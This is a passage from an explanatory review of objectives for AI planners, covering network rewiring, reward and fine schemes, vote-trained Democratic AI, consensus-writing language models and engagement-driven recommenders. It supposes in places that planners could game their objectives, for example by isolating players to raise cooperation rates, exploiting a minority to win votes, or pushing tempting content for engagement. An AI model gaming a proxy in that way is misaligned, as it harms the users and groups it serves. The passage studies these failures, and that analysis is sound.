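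Fourteen groups with 224 participants played under this rule. Cooperation rose over the game, and the results did not differ significantly from the learned planner's. With only 13 or 14 groups per condition, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the rule clearly outperformed static networks, random recommendations and clustering, and it produced the same kind of core and periphery.

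The learned planner takes the whole network into account, but the rule's success suggests that it didn't need to. Following the rule doesn't require knowing how many neighbours a person has or how those neighbours are linked to one another. To use the rule in a lasting community, a designer would have to replace the round number with something else. The rule becomes stricter because the game is near its end, and a community that new people keep joining has no common first or last round. The designer could count the rounds since each person joined, though these experiments didn't test that.

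Many groups under the learned planner and the encouragement planner ended up with dense networks, so the number of links might have explained their high cooperation. McKee and colleagues tested this with a "neutral" planner, which produced about as many links as the learned planner but ignored people's choices. Cooperation fell significantly in its 12 groups, so having many links wasn't enough and the choice of whom to link mattered.

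### What the cooperation rate leaves out

It is easy to read the cooperation rate as a measure of how well a group is doing, but in the network game the two can come far apart. Every link that a cooperator holds adds 0.05 to the group's total, and defectors' choices add nothing. If *d*ᵢ is the number of links that player *i* has, the group's payoff in a round is

0.05 × Σ *d*ᵢ, summed over the players who cooperate.

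A link between two cooperators counts twice, once for each of them, and adds 0.10. A link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05, and a link between two defectors adds nothing. Sixteen people can have at most 120 links, which gives these totals:

| Network of 16 people | Cooperation rate | Links held by cooperators | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links, everyone cooperates | 100% | 0 | 0 |
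| Eight separate pairs, everyone cooperates | 100% | 16 | 0.80 |
| All 120 links, half cooperate | 50% | 120 | 6.00 |
| All 120 links, everyone cooperates | 100% | 240 | 12.00 |

The game's rules allow players to have no neighbours, and players without neighbours can all cooperate at no cost while earning nothing. A planner rewarded only for the cooperation rate would have some reason to isolate players. Each link it removed would make cooperating less costly, and training would not penalise it for the lost earnings.

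Comparisons between real groups can mislead in the same way. Suppose a group has 36 links, which is 30% of the maximum, and 42.8% of its members cooperate. If cooperators have as many links as other members, the group earns 0.05 × 0.428 × 72 = 1.54 per round. A fully connected group of the same size earns that much with only 13% of its members cooperating. In the main experiment, the learned planner's groups did well on both cooperation and capital, so the choice of measure would not have changed the favourable verdict.

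How best to rewire a network to sustain cooperation depends on the game. In Oin and colleagues' simulated networks, players keep the same links throughout, and a player with *d* links needs at least *d* + 1 units to cooperate. If a planner could add links, each new one would raise the minimum that player needs and might leave a poor player unable to contribute at all.

### What happens when a planner maximises links

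If people's choices never changed, adding links would never lower the group's total payoff. A planner that looked only at the current round would therefore connect every cooperator to everyone else.

The argument for breaking a link depends on its effect in later rounds. Suppose a cooperator has ten links, one of them to a defector, and is 80% likely to cooperate next round. If each link adds 0.05 to the group's payoff when she cooperates, her expected addition is 0.8 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.40. If breaking the link with the defector raises her probability of cooperating to 95%, her expected addition rises to 0.95 × 9 × 0.05 = 0.4275, even though she has one link fewer. A planner that maximises total payoff can learn to break such links only if its objective includes the next round.

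McKee and colleagues tested 208 people in 13 groups with a planner designed to make the network as dense as possible. It produced significantly more links than the learned planner, but cooperation fell steeply. The fitted coefficient for the change in cooperation over time was −0.51, compared with −0.24 in static networks, where cooperation fell to 42.8%.

In a dense network, each defector benefits from almost every cooperator, and cooperating is expensive, costing a player with 15 neighbours 0.75 a round. People could refuse links to defectors, but the planner kept recommending those links.

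Although cooperation fell, these groups may not have earned less than the static ones, because they had many more links to earn from. But the fall shows how a group can lose the behaviour that makes its links valuable, since even a complete network produces nothing if everyone eventually defects.

The number of links resembles a measure of engagement, although McKee and colleagues don't make the comparison. A social network company can count the connections its users accept without knowing whether those users are better off. If it treats a high count as success in itself, it has the same problem as the planner that maximised density, because a link to someone who exploits you counts as much as one to someone who helps you.

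The comparison is limited because people in the game have to deal with every neighbour in every round, whereas users of a social network can ignore most of their contacts. The researchers also built this planner to pursue density directly instead of training it, so its failure is evidence about maximising density, not about what reinforcement learning would do with the same objective. A trained planner might learn that being slightly selective makes people accept more recommendations.

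### When cooperation costs more than it produces

Making or breaking a link costs nothing to administer in these experiments, but a group that pays people to cooperate can spend more on cooperation than it gains from it. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, using mathematics and simulated players who tend to copy whoever earns more.

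In their two-player game, cooperating costs *c* and gives another player *b*. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives *a*θ. If *a* is 0.8, a fifth of the money is lost on the way. Welfare is the total of everyone's payoffs minus what the institution spends, so when *i* people cooperate it equals

*i* × (*b* − *c* + (*a* − 1)θ).

In a population of 100 with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, each cooperator adds 1 − 0.2θ to welfare, where θ is the reward. Cooperators begin to earn more than defectors when the reward reaches about 1.28, and each then adds about 0.74. A reward of 3 makes cooperation more secure but reduces the addition to 0.40. At a reward of 5, the money lost in paying cooperators equals the welfare their cooperation produces.

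An institution that maximised the frequency of cooperation would keep raising the reward, because a larger reward always makes cooperation more frequent in this model. One that minimised its spending could make the opposite mistake and set the reward too low. If *a* is more than 1, as it might be for a public award that means more to the recipient than it costs to give, each unit of spending adds more than one unit to people's payoffs. The cheapest reward that achieves a target level of cooperation is then smaller than the reward that would do most for welfare.

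Fines work differently. The institution spends θ on each defector, who loses *â*θ, where *â* is the efficiency of punishment. Both amounts count against welfare:

*i* × (*b* − *c*) − (100 − *i*) × (1 + *â*)θ.

Nguyen and colleagues find that the best fine is often zero unless cooperation produces very large benefits. In their example of a useful fine, the benefit is 25 times the cost. Under ordinary conditions, rewards nearly always produced higher welfare than fines.

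This last result depends on how welfare is added up over time. The total includes only the steps in which the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so a population that takes longer to settle on one choice can score higher for that reason alone. With 100 players who almost always copy the higher earner, the score is about two-thirds higher at the exact point where cooperation and defection have equal payoffs than just above it, mainly because the population drifts for longer before it settles.

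Leaving out settled populations also puts fines at a disadvantage. Once everyone cooperates, the institution has nobody to fine but must keep paying rewards. Welfare under the second formula is then 100 × (*b* − *c*) whatever the size of the fine, while inefficient rewards still waste money every round. Baumann and colleagues' planner switched from rewards to fines in similar circumstances. A total that included long periods of full cooperation could therefore favour fines over inefficient rewards, if the fines were large enough to keep people cooperating.

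## Votes as the objective: choosing how to share group earnings

In a 2022 study, Koster and colleagues trained a planner to divide a group's shared fund in whatever way would win the most votes from the group's members, a method they call Democratic AI. The common-pool and network planners had instead learned from money and cooperation, and the players had no say in which planner they got.

### The game and the vote

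*HCMD-zero* later reused this game. Each round, one of four players receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the condition. Contributions to the fund grow by 60% before a mechanism divides them. Under equal sharing, contributing a coin therefore costs the player 0.6 coins and makes the group 0.6 coins richer, which is the usual public goods dilemma.

Unequal endowments make the problem harder. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, full contributions produce a fund of 35.2 coins, which equal sharing divides into 8.8 for each player. The rich player would have 10 coins if nobody contributed, so he has no reason even to want the group to cooperate.

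Each group first played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under each of two rival mechanisms, with the order varied between groups. The players then voted for one of the two. Nobody explained the mechanisms to them, so they had to judge from what they received. Each vote raised a mechanism's chance of being used in the last four rounds by 25 percentage points, so voting against one's real preference could only make the preferred mechanism less likely.

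### Three handwritten rivals

The researchers compared the planner with three rules, each named after a view in political philosophy:

- Strict egalitarian gives everyone an equal share of the fund.
- Libertarian gives each player 1.6 times what that player contributed.
- Liberal egalitarian divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed, so a poor player who gives 4 coins out of 4 gets as much as a rich one who gives 10 out of 10.

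If the rich player contributes 5 of his 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs, the fund is 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The rules divide it as follows:

| | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 6.8 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Each of the others | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

The libertarian rule removes the dilemma but preserves the inequality between players. The liberal egalitarian rule reduces inequality at the rich player's expense. In the example, he ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 he kept, but would have had 10 if he had contributed nothing.

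People responded largely as expected from these incentives. In an experiment with 756 participants, contributions fell under the strict egalitarian rule, and the rich player's contributions rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players were poorer.

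To find the toughest opponent, the researchers defined a family of rules that blend these three and had virtual players vote between them. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so they trained the planner to take votes from it. A virtual player's probability of voting for mechanism A over mechanism B was

1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 (x_A − x_B))),

where x is what the player received from the fund over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment. The researchers chose this measure because it had best predicted the votes of real people in pilot games.

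### What people voted for

The planner won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the preprint of the study, break down the planner's share by what the three other players received:

| Coins for each of the others | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
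|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% |

The conditions in the last column add up to 951 of 1,768 votes (53.8%) against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the paper reports a total of 951 of 1,744. The number of participants in the whole study also fits 1,768, so 53.8% is probably right.

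Across the two most unequal conditions combined, the planner won 47.4% of votes against the handwritten liberal egalitarian rule, and the paper finds no reliable difference. But the test was one-sided, so it could not have shown that the planner was behind. In the most unequal condition, the planner won 43.5% of votes, which suggests that people preferred the liberal egalitarian rule, though votes from the same group are related, so the evidence is weaker than the number of votes implies.

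With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, because everyone's contribution is a fraction of the same 10 coins. The planner's 64.5% and 59.9% in the bottom row are therefore two measurements of the same comparison. Across the four unequal conditions, the planner won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%) against the liberal egalitarian rule, its strongest rival. Its lead was statistically reliable in the two moderately unequal conditions combined, but most of its overall lead over this rule came from groups with equal endowments. The later planner in *HCMD-zero* also had only a narrow lead over this rule.

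The planner clearly beat two well-known ways of sharing money, but the evidence that it improved on the third for unequal groups is weak. The virtual players' votes also poorly predicted how much support it would get from real players. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner received between 51.0% and 51.9% of the virtual players' votes in every condition, while its share of real players' votes ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

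### The learned rule

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner mostly paid people according to the fraction of their endowment they had contributed. The main difference was that it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their endowment.

Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and three contribute everything while the fourth contributes 3. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the fourth player 4.8 coins back, so he ends up with 11.8, more than the 10 he would have had by contributing nothing. If he gets nothing back, as he nearly would under the planner, he ends up with 7, and the others share the 4.8 coins. Contributing then leaves a player better off only if he contributes a lot.

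Tacchetti and colleagues add that when endowments were equal, the planner overcompensated people for contributing, presumably so that they would learn faster that contributing raised their earnings. This may explain why the planner beat the libertarian rule in that condition. Under that rule, contributing everything is already each player's best choice, so a planner can do little to improve the incentives except make them easier to notice.

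The planner bases each decision only on the current round, which makes its policy fairly easy to describe. Players rated it as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule. The researchers found this odd, because equal sharing is such a simple rule.

### A planner without human data, and human referees

Koster and colleagues also tested whether the planner needed to learn from human behaviour. They trained a second planner on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to raise their own payoffs. These players voted by the same formula as the other virtual players, so the second planner still relied on human data to learn what wins votes.

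In the unequal conditions, it learned to pay the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, and neglect the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less. The original planner won 57.2% of 736 votes against it. With equal endowments, the two planners behaved almost identically, and people had no reliable preference between them.

The last comparison was between the planner and human referees. The researchers recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 then played one game under a human referee and one under the planner, without being told which was which. The planner won 62.4% of the votes. Human referees were less willing than the planner to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing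 most of what they had.

The referees had the advantage of being able to remember who had free ridden in earlier rounds, but they had practised on only three full games and one short one, while the planner had trained on about five million. The result is good evidence that the planner was better at this game than lightly trained people. It provides little evidence about how the planner would compare with experienced mediators, or whether people would accept a planner's decisions if they knew their source.

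### The argument for votes

A designer who trains on votes doesn't have to choose between total payoff, equality and the other measures of welfare. Koster and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. The argument assumes that players know what is in their interest, that their votes reveal it, and that a majority is entitled to decide when players disagree.

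Players know what they received in each game, but ten rounds may be too few to judge a mechanism. Suppose mechanism A earns each player 8 coins a round for five rounds, while the group learns how it works, and 14 a round after that. Mechanism B earns each player 12 coins every round. After ten rounds, A has earned each player 110 coins and B has earned 120, so informed voters choose B. After 40 rounds, A would have earned them 530 and B 480.

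Training on votes after ten rounds therefore favours mechanisms that people learn quickly over those that are best once learned. If Tacchetti and colleagues are right about why the planner overpaid contributors, part of its popularity came from helping people learn the game, which matters much less to a group that already knows it. Explaining the mechanisms would help with inexperience but might also change the result. Koster and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose differently when they read about their options than when they try them.

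The second premise, that votes reveal players' interests, would fail if people voted for whatever they had experienced most recently. Suppose 30% of voters always choose the mechanism they played last and 60% of the rest prefer A. If half the groups play A last and half play B last, A wins 57% of the votes. When the order is balanced like this, the habit shrinks A's lead but can't reverse it, so varying the order was important. If everyone plays B last, however, A wins only 42%. Outside a laboratory, voters have usually all experienced the same policy most recently, and a planner that knew the date of the vote could be generous only in the weeks before it.

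After voting in the experiment, participants said which mechanism they expected to be fairer, better for everyone and better for them personally, among other things. Their answer about their own earnings was by far the best predictor of their vote, though their other answers, including the one about fairness, also helped to predict it. A high vote share is therefore mainly evidence that many players expected to gain. In the common-pool study, players rated a simple rule higher than the retrained planner even though the planner produced a larger total, so approval can depend on more than the group's earnings.

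### When three players gain by exploiting the fourth

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because a vote shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose four players each have an endowment of 10 coins. Over the whole game, one player earns 30 coins less under one planner than under its rival, and the other three each earn 10 more. By the voting formula, each of the three who gain votes for that planner with a probability of 0.80, and the player who loses does so with a probability of 0.015, so the expected total is 2.42 votes out of 4.

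If the planner instead takes 100 coins from the same player, still gives 10 to each of the others and wastes the remaining 70, it can expect 2.41 votes. Once someone is almost certain to vote against the planner, harming that person more loses it almost no further votes. Maximising total payoff would rule out the waste but not the original transfer, and a maximin rule would rule out both.

In the actual game, the rich player could protect himself by keeping his coins, as he did under the planner trained on self-interested players. That protection came from the rules, not from the vote. If players had to contribute everything, as people have to pay taxes, the majority could take the rich player's money and he couldn't respond by contributing less.

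Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk, which they call the tyranny of the majority. They consider it less acute in their experiment because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one, as they do in most real distributions of income. This reasoning holds only while the disadvantaged are the majority, because nothing in the objective favours them. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training would reward pleasing the rich.

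Their suggested remedy is to add protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as laws limit what elected majorities may do. For example, the designer could guarantee each player at least what they would have had without the mechanism. This seems sensible, but somebody other than the voters has to choose the guarantee, which gives up part of what made votes attractive.

### Other ways to vote, and other voters

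Tacchetti and colleagues mention more sophisticated voting rules as another way to treat groups fairly. Researchers have used one such rule, the Borda count, to set a planner's objective. It awards points by rank, so with five options, a voter's first choice gets 4 points, the second gets 3, and so on down to 0 for the last.

Suppose four players rank five mechanisms, and a Borda count decides the winner. Three players rank an exploitative mechanism A first and a fair mechanism B second, while the fourth ranks B first and A last. B wins by 13 points to 12, although a majority prefers A. If the other three mechanisms are removed, A wins by 3 points to 1. The fourth player's protection therefore depends on options that nobody ranks first, and whoever draws up the list can add or remove them. With only two mechanisms, as in the Democratic AI experiments, a Borda count gives the same result as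 a simple vote.

Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss selecting voters who have a stake in the decision or drawing a representative sample by lot. Either would improve on crowd workers from the United Kingdom and the United States, who don't represent any particular population. A representative sample would give a minority its proportionate share of votes, but the rest could still outvote it, and having a vote didn't protect the exploited player in the example.

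One could also try to avoid a collective choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training a language model on the combined preferences of many people suppresses minority views. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the combination becomes direct with everyone. The paper proposes giving each user a model that follows that user's own preferences. This works when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else's, but four players who share a fund can't each have their own rule for dividing it, because the shares could add up to more than the fund.

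### Whether voting is enough for democracy

Another objection is that even a good vote wouldn't make the procedure democratic. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describe Democratic AI as experimental economics combined with machine learning. They point to theories of democracy that emphasise competition between political leaders, organised groups pressing their members' interests, or public argument. In the last of these, deliberative democracy, people may change their minds as they discuss a question, whereas a planner that collects preferences and maximises votes treats those preferences as fixed.

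Part of this dispute is about a name. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to discover policies that elected people could then consider, with researchers choosing the rival policies and examining the result. They don't propose to hand government over to a planner. The point about deliberation is more serious. The rich player couldn't tell the others why he had stopped contributing, and they couldn't offer him a better deal. A conversation might have produced a rule that all four preferred to any on offer. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on Democratic AI, largely accept the criticism. They write that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, and they hope that language models can help people deliberate.

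### Language models that write statements for a group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that a group would endorse. People in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and a welfare rule combined the predictions to choose one statement.

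The rule came from a family with one adjustable number, α, which sets how much weight goes to those who agree least. For predicted agreement u₁, …, uₙ, it is

W = [(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0, this is the average. As α approaches 1, it becomes the *n*th root of the product, which gives the same ranking as Nash welfare, and with very large α it approaches the minimum. Suppose one statement scores 7, 7, 7 and 2 with four people, and another scores 5 with everyone. The first has the higher average and product, but the second has the higher minimum.

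Unlike a simple vote, this accounts for how strongly people feel, provided that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues assume. They then compared the rules by showing people statements chosen by the average, the product and the minimum. The choice of rule made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the strongest dissenter's agreement. In the only comparison with a statistically significant difference, statements chosen by the average satisfied the strongest dissenter better than those chosen by the minimum.

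The researchers think that choosing by the average had already helped dissenters, so the other rules could improve little on it. If one of the 16 drafts scores 6 with everyone, all three rules prefer it to both statements in the example. Pleasing everyone is easier with words than with money, because a sentence can please one person without taking anything from another. The result is therefore no reason to think the choice of rule matters little when a planner divides a fund.

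In more than 70% of comparisons, people preferred the chosen statements to those of a model that had only received instructions. In 41% of the cases where a question had divided the group, the model wrote at least one statement that everyone agreed with. In some trials, the researchers secretly withheld one or two people's opinions from the model. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, though they rated the statements' quality about the same. So the model's statements reflected the group's opinions and weren't just ones that anyone would like.

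A consensus statement can hide the fact that someone's proposal was rejected. In Bakker and colleagues' speed-limit example, two people thought the limits were mostly fine and one wanted them lowered to reduce pollution and deaths. The chosen statement calls current limits appropriate, asks for stricter enforcement near places such as schools, and recommends teaching drivers about fuel and pollution. It reflects the third person's reasons but omits the proposal to lower the limits. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous or use it to justify a decision that the group never made.

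A later study by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, brought the method closer to deliberation. Participants criticised the model's first statement, and the model revised it, again aiming to maximise the group's approval. In the study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

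This partly answers Sætra and colleagues, since people's views did change, but the participants discussed the question through a model, not with one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that such systems should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Approval also becomes harder to interpret when the system seeking it can change people's minds. A group may endorse a statement because it has moved closer to the members' views or because their views have moved closer to it, and the approval rating is the same either way.

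## Engagement as the objective in recommender systems

The planner here is a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts, videos or films each user sees and in what order. Its usual objective is engagement. Most online services record what people do and treat heavy use as a sign of success, instead of having users vote on a policy after they have lived under it.

### How a recommender ranks posts

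When someone opens an app, the recommender has a large set of posts it could show. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour predicts what this user would do, such as click, reply, keep viewing for some number of seconds or come back the next day. The recommender multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × expected seconds of viewing + w₄ × P(return visit)

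The system then shows the posts in order of score. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) describes a linear weighting of behaviours as the typical approach. All three authors worked for Twitter (now X) or advised it at the time.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and each second of viewing 0.01, and that return visits don't count. A holiday photograph with a 30% chance of a click, a 1% chance of a reply and 20 expected seconds of viewing scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60. A political post with a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of a reply and 10 expected seconds scores 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.80, so it ranks first. If the weight on replies falls to 2, the photograph ranks first, with 0.52 to the post's 0.40. Milli and colleagues point out that it is hard to check whether a set of weights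 matches what the designer meant by value, and that the right weights change over time. For example, after Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user liked it.

Film services rank fewer, longer items. Netflix uses one algorithm to select and order the rows on its homepage and others to order the titles within each row, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). About 80% of viewing hours come from these recommendations. The study defines engagement as total viewing volume, but states that its measures are not the core metrics that Netflix optimises.

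A recommender can rank posts badly even if it predicts users' behaviour perfectly. Suppose it has room for one post and counts only how many users open it. Ignoring a post is worth 0 to a user.

| | Users who open it | Value to a user who opens it | Expected value per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to repairing a bicycle | 30% | +2 | +0.6 |
| Account of a celebrity quarrel | 60% | −1 | −0.6 |

The recommender shows the quarrel because twice as many people open it. Showing it to 1,000 users produces 600 opens and a loss of 600 units, whereas the guide would have produced 300 opens and a gain of 600. If the quarrel were worth more than +1 to each person who opened it, ranking by opens would have picked the better item. The recommender can't distinguish these cases because its data include opens but not what the items were worth to users.

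### Impulse and considered preference

The example assumes that people open things that leave them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen with a model in which impulse and considered preference conflict. A user goes through a stream of items one at a time. If an item appeals to impulse, the user moves on to the next without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the user decides deliberately whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

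- *v* is the average value of an item, on reflection, while the user still wants to be there.
- *W* is what the time spent on an item would have been worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which the paper calls moreishness.

The part of the session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these adds v − W to the user's welfare. After that the user has had enough and gets no more value, but stays for as long as each item triggers the impulse. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each at a cost of W. So

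expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The user also decides deliberately whether to visit at all, and stays away if expected welfare is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items, and the results depend on moreishness as follows:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items per session | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
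| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

Session length alone doesn't determine welfare. A session of 14 items could also come from content with no moreishness that the user wants 14 items of, and welfare would then be 28 instead of 1. The change in welfare depends on how many of the additional items are unwanted. If v stays the same, each additional wanted item adds v − W to welfare and each unwanted one subtracts W. More engagement therefore lowers welfare when unwanted items make up more than (v − W)/v of the increase, which is two-thirds in this example.

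A company usually chooses among many kinds of content that differ in all these respects. The paper proves that if the content that maximises engagement doesn't maximise users' welfare, it must either be more moreish than the content that does, or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second case can happen even when users never act on impulse. Suppose W = 1 and p = 0. A concise course of instructional videos, with items worth 5 and q = 0.5, takes two items and produces a welfare of 8. A padded version, with items worth 1.5 and q = 0.9, takes ten items because learners need longer to find out what they came for, and it produces a welfare of 5.

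Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v = 3 + p in the earlier example, welfare rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement nearly maximises welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare the company to a party host who refills whichever bowl is emptying, which works well for salad but badly for potato chips.

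The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem. A volunteer who wrote a browser add-on to rerank people's feeds would have the same behavioural data and could make the same mistake. The model is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how moreish any real service is. It also assumes that users know what a visit is worth to them on average and that the content doesn't change them, so it leaves out the possibility that a recommender makes its users easier to engage.

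### Inferring value from several signals

Milli and colleagues keep the behavioural data but replace the weighted sum with an estimate of the probability that a user values a post, given everything the user did. They assume that a user either values a post or doesn't. Since nobody observes this directly, the method needs an anchor, which is one behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They fitted the model to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets.

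A simplified calculation shows how the anchor helps infer value from other behaviours. Suppose users press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they click, then 1.4/4 = 35% of the clicked notifications are unvalued and 65% are valued. If they press it on only 0.28% of the notifications they reply to, 7% of those are unvalued and 93% are valued. The rates are invented, but the results match the study's estimates of 0.652 for a click and 0.932 for a reply.

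The calculation assumes that someone who doesn't value a notification is equally likely to press the button whatever else they have done. This turned out to be false, because people often clicked on a notification to see what it was and then pressed the button. When the researchers left this behavior out of the model, the estimate for a click was 0.316. That is below the model's prior of 0.5, so a click counted as evidence that the user did not value the notification. Including the behavior produced the more plausible figure.

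The method can also learn from combinations of behaviours, whereas a weighted sum treats each behaviour separately. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had entered it by opening the notification on the phone's home screen (0.906), but much weaker evidence if the user had clicked on the notification inside the app (0.641), since that user was already in the app.

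Milli and colleagues argue that a rise in engagement can't validate a measure meant to differ from engagement. They instead checked whether the estimates looked sensible, for instance whether a reply counted for more than a click. This is a weak test because they revised the model after an earlier version failed it, although they had a good independent reason to do so. The estimates also rest on rough assumptions, such as that users valued half of the notifications an algorithm chose and none of those sent at random. They recommend further checks against surveys, interviews and the number of users who complain or leave.

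A deeper problem is that the anchor identifies posts people reject when they see them, but may miss the ones they can't resist. The paper mentions that people may reply to a post because they are angry, yet its method finds that replies are strong evidence of value. Someone absorbed in an argument has no reason to press "See less often", even if the next day he regrets the time he spent. In the two-post example, the method would favour the bicycle guide only if readers of the quarrel pressed the button more often than readers of the guide.

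### Temptation and the alternatives to the platform

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model the posts that people can't resist. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really gains from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more impulsive users. The user can also choose something outside the platform. Suppose λ = 0.25:

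| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling (outside) | −4 | 7 | 4.25 |
| Studying for an exam (outside) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary fails because gambling has a higher score. The best recommendation is the science show alone. Adding the cat videos as a second option makes the user worse off, because the user watches them instead. If the user would otherwise study, even the documentary does slight harm, so the platform should recommend nothing.

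Recommending what people say they want isn't enough if they then choose something else. For example, one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

Anwar and colleagues therefore set out to maximise the enrichment that users get from whatever they end up doing, on the platform or off it. They prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest value of

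P(chosen) × its enrichment + (1 − P(chosen)) × expected enrichment of the alternative.

The proof assumes that the recommender knows everything except which alternative is available. Under the rule, the choice between the bicycle guide and the quarrel depends on the value of that alternative. If users who open nothing get x instead of 0, the guide produces 0.6 + 0.7x and the quarrel produces −0.6 + 0.4x. The guide is better unless x is below −4, when the quarrel is better because it leaves fewer users with the alternative.

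Simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items followed the same pattern. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by users' ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because it kept people from something worse, but it did harm when the alternatives were more enriching, by drawing people away from them. The proposed strategy did best throughout, which is unsurprising because the simulated users followed the model exactly. Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate what users were shown and assume that ratings reflect only enrichment. They also think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

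### Three differences from the group objectives

Unlike payoff, engagement measures how much people use a system rather than what they get from it. An hour that a user regrets spending on a feed still adds an hour to engagement, whereas a round of the common-pool game in which players receive nothing adds nothing to the planner's score. The cooperation rate and the number of links share some of this weakness because they also count behaviour. Under McKee and colleagues' density planner, the number of links rose while cooperation collapsed.

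Companies also usually predict and add up engagement user by user, which leaves out harm to other people. Suppose 1,000 pupils watch a video that mocks a girl at their school. Each gets 0.1 units of amusement, and she loses 300 units without opening it. The video gains 1,000 views, but the school is 200 units worse off. If she keeps coming back to read the comments, engagement rises further. Total payoff is also a sum over people, but it includes what each person loses through the actions of others. When someone in the network game stops cooperating, each neighbour receives 0.10 less and the total falls. A designer can subtract some of the missing harm from an engagement score, as Huang and colleagues did by penalising their simulated planner for toxic replies, but has to anticipate each harm.

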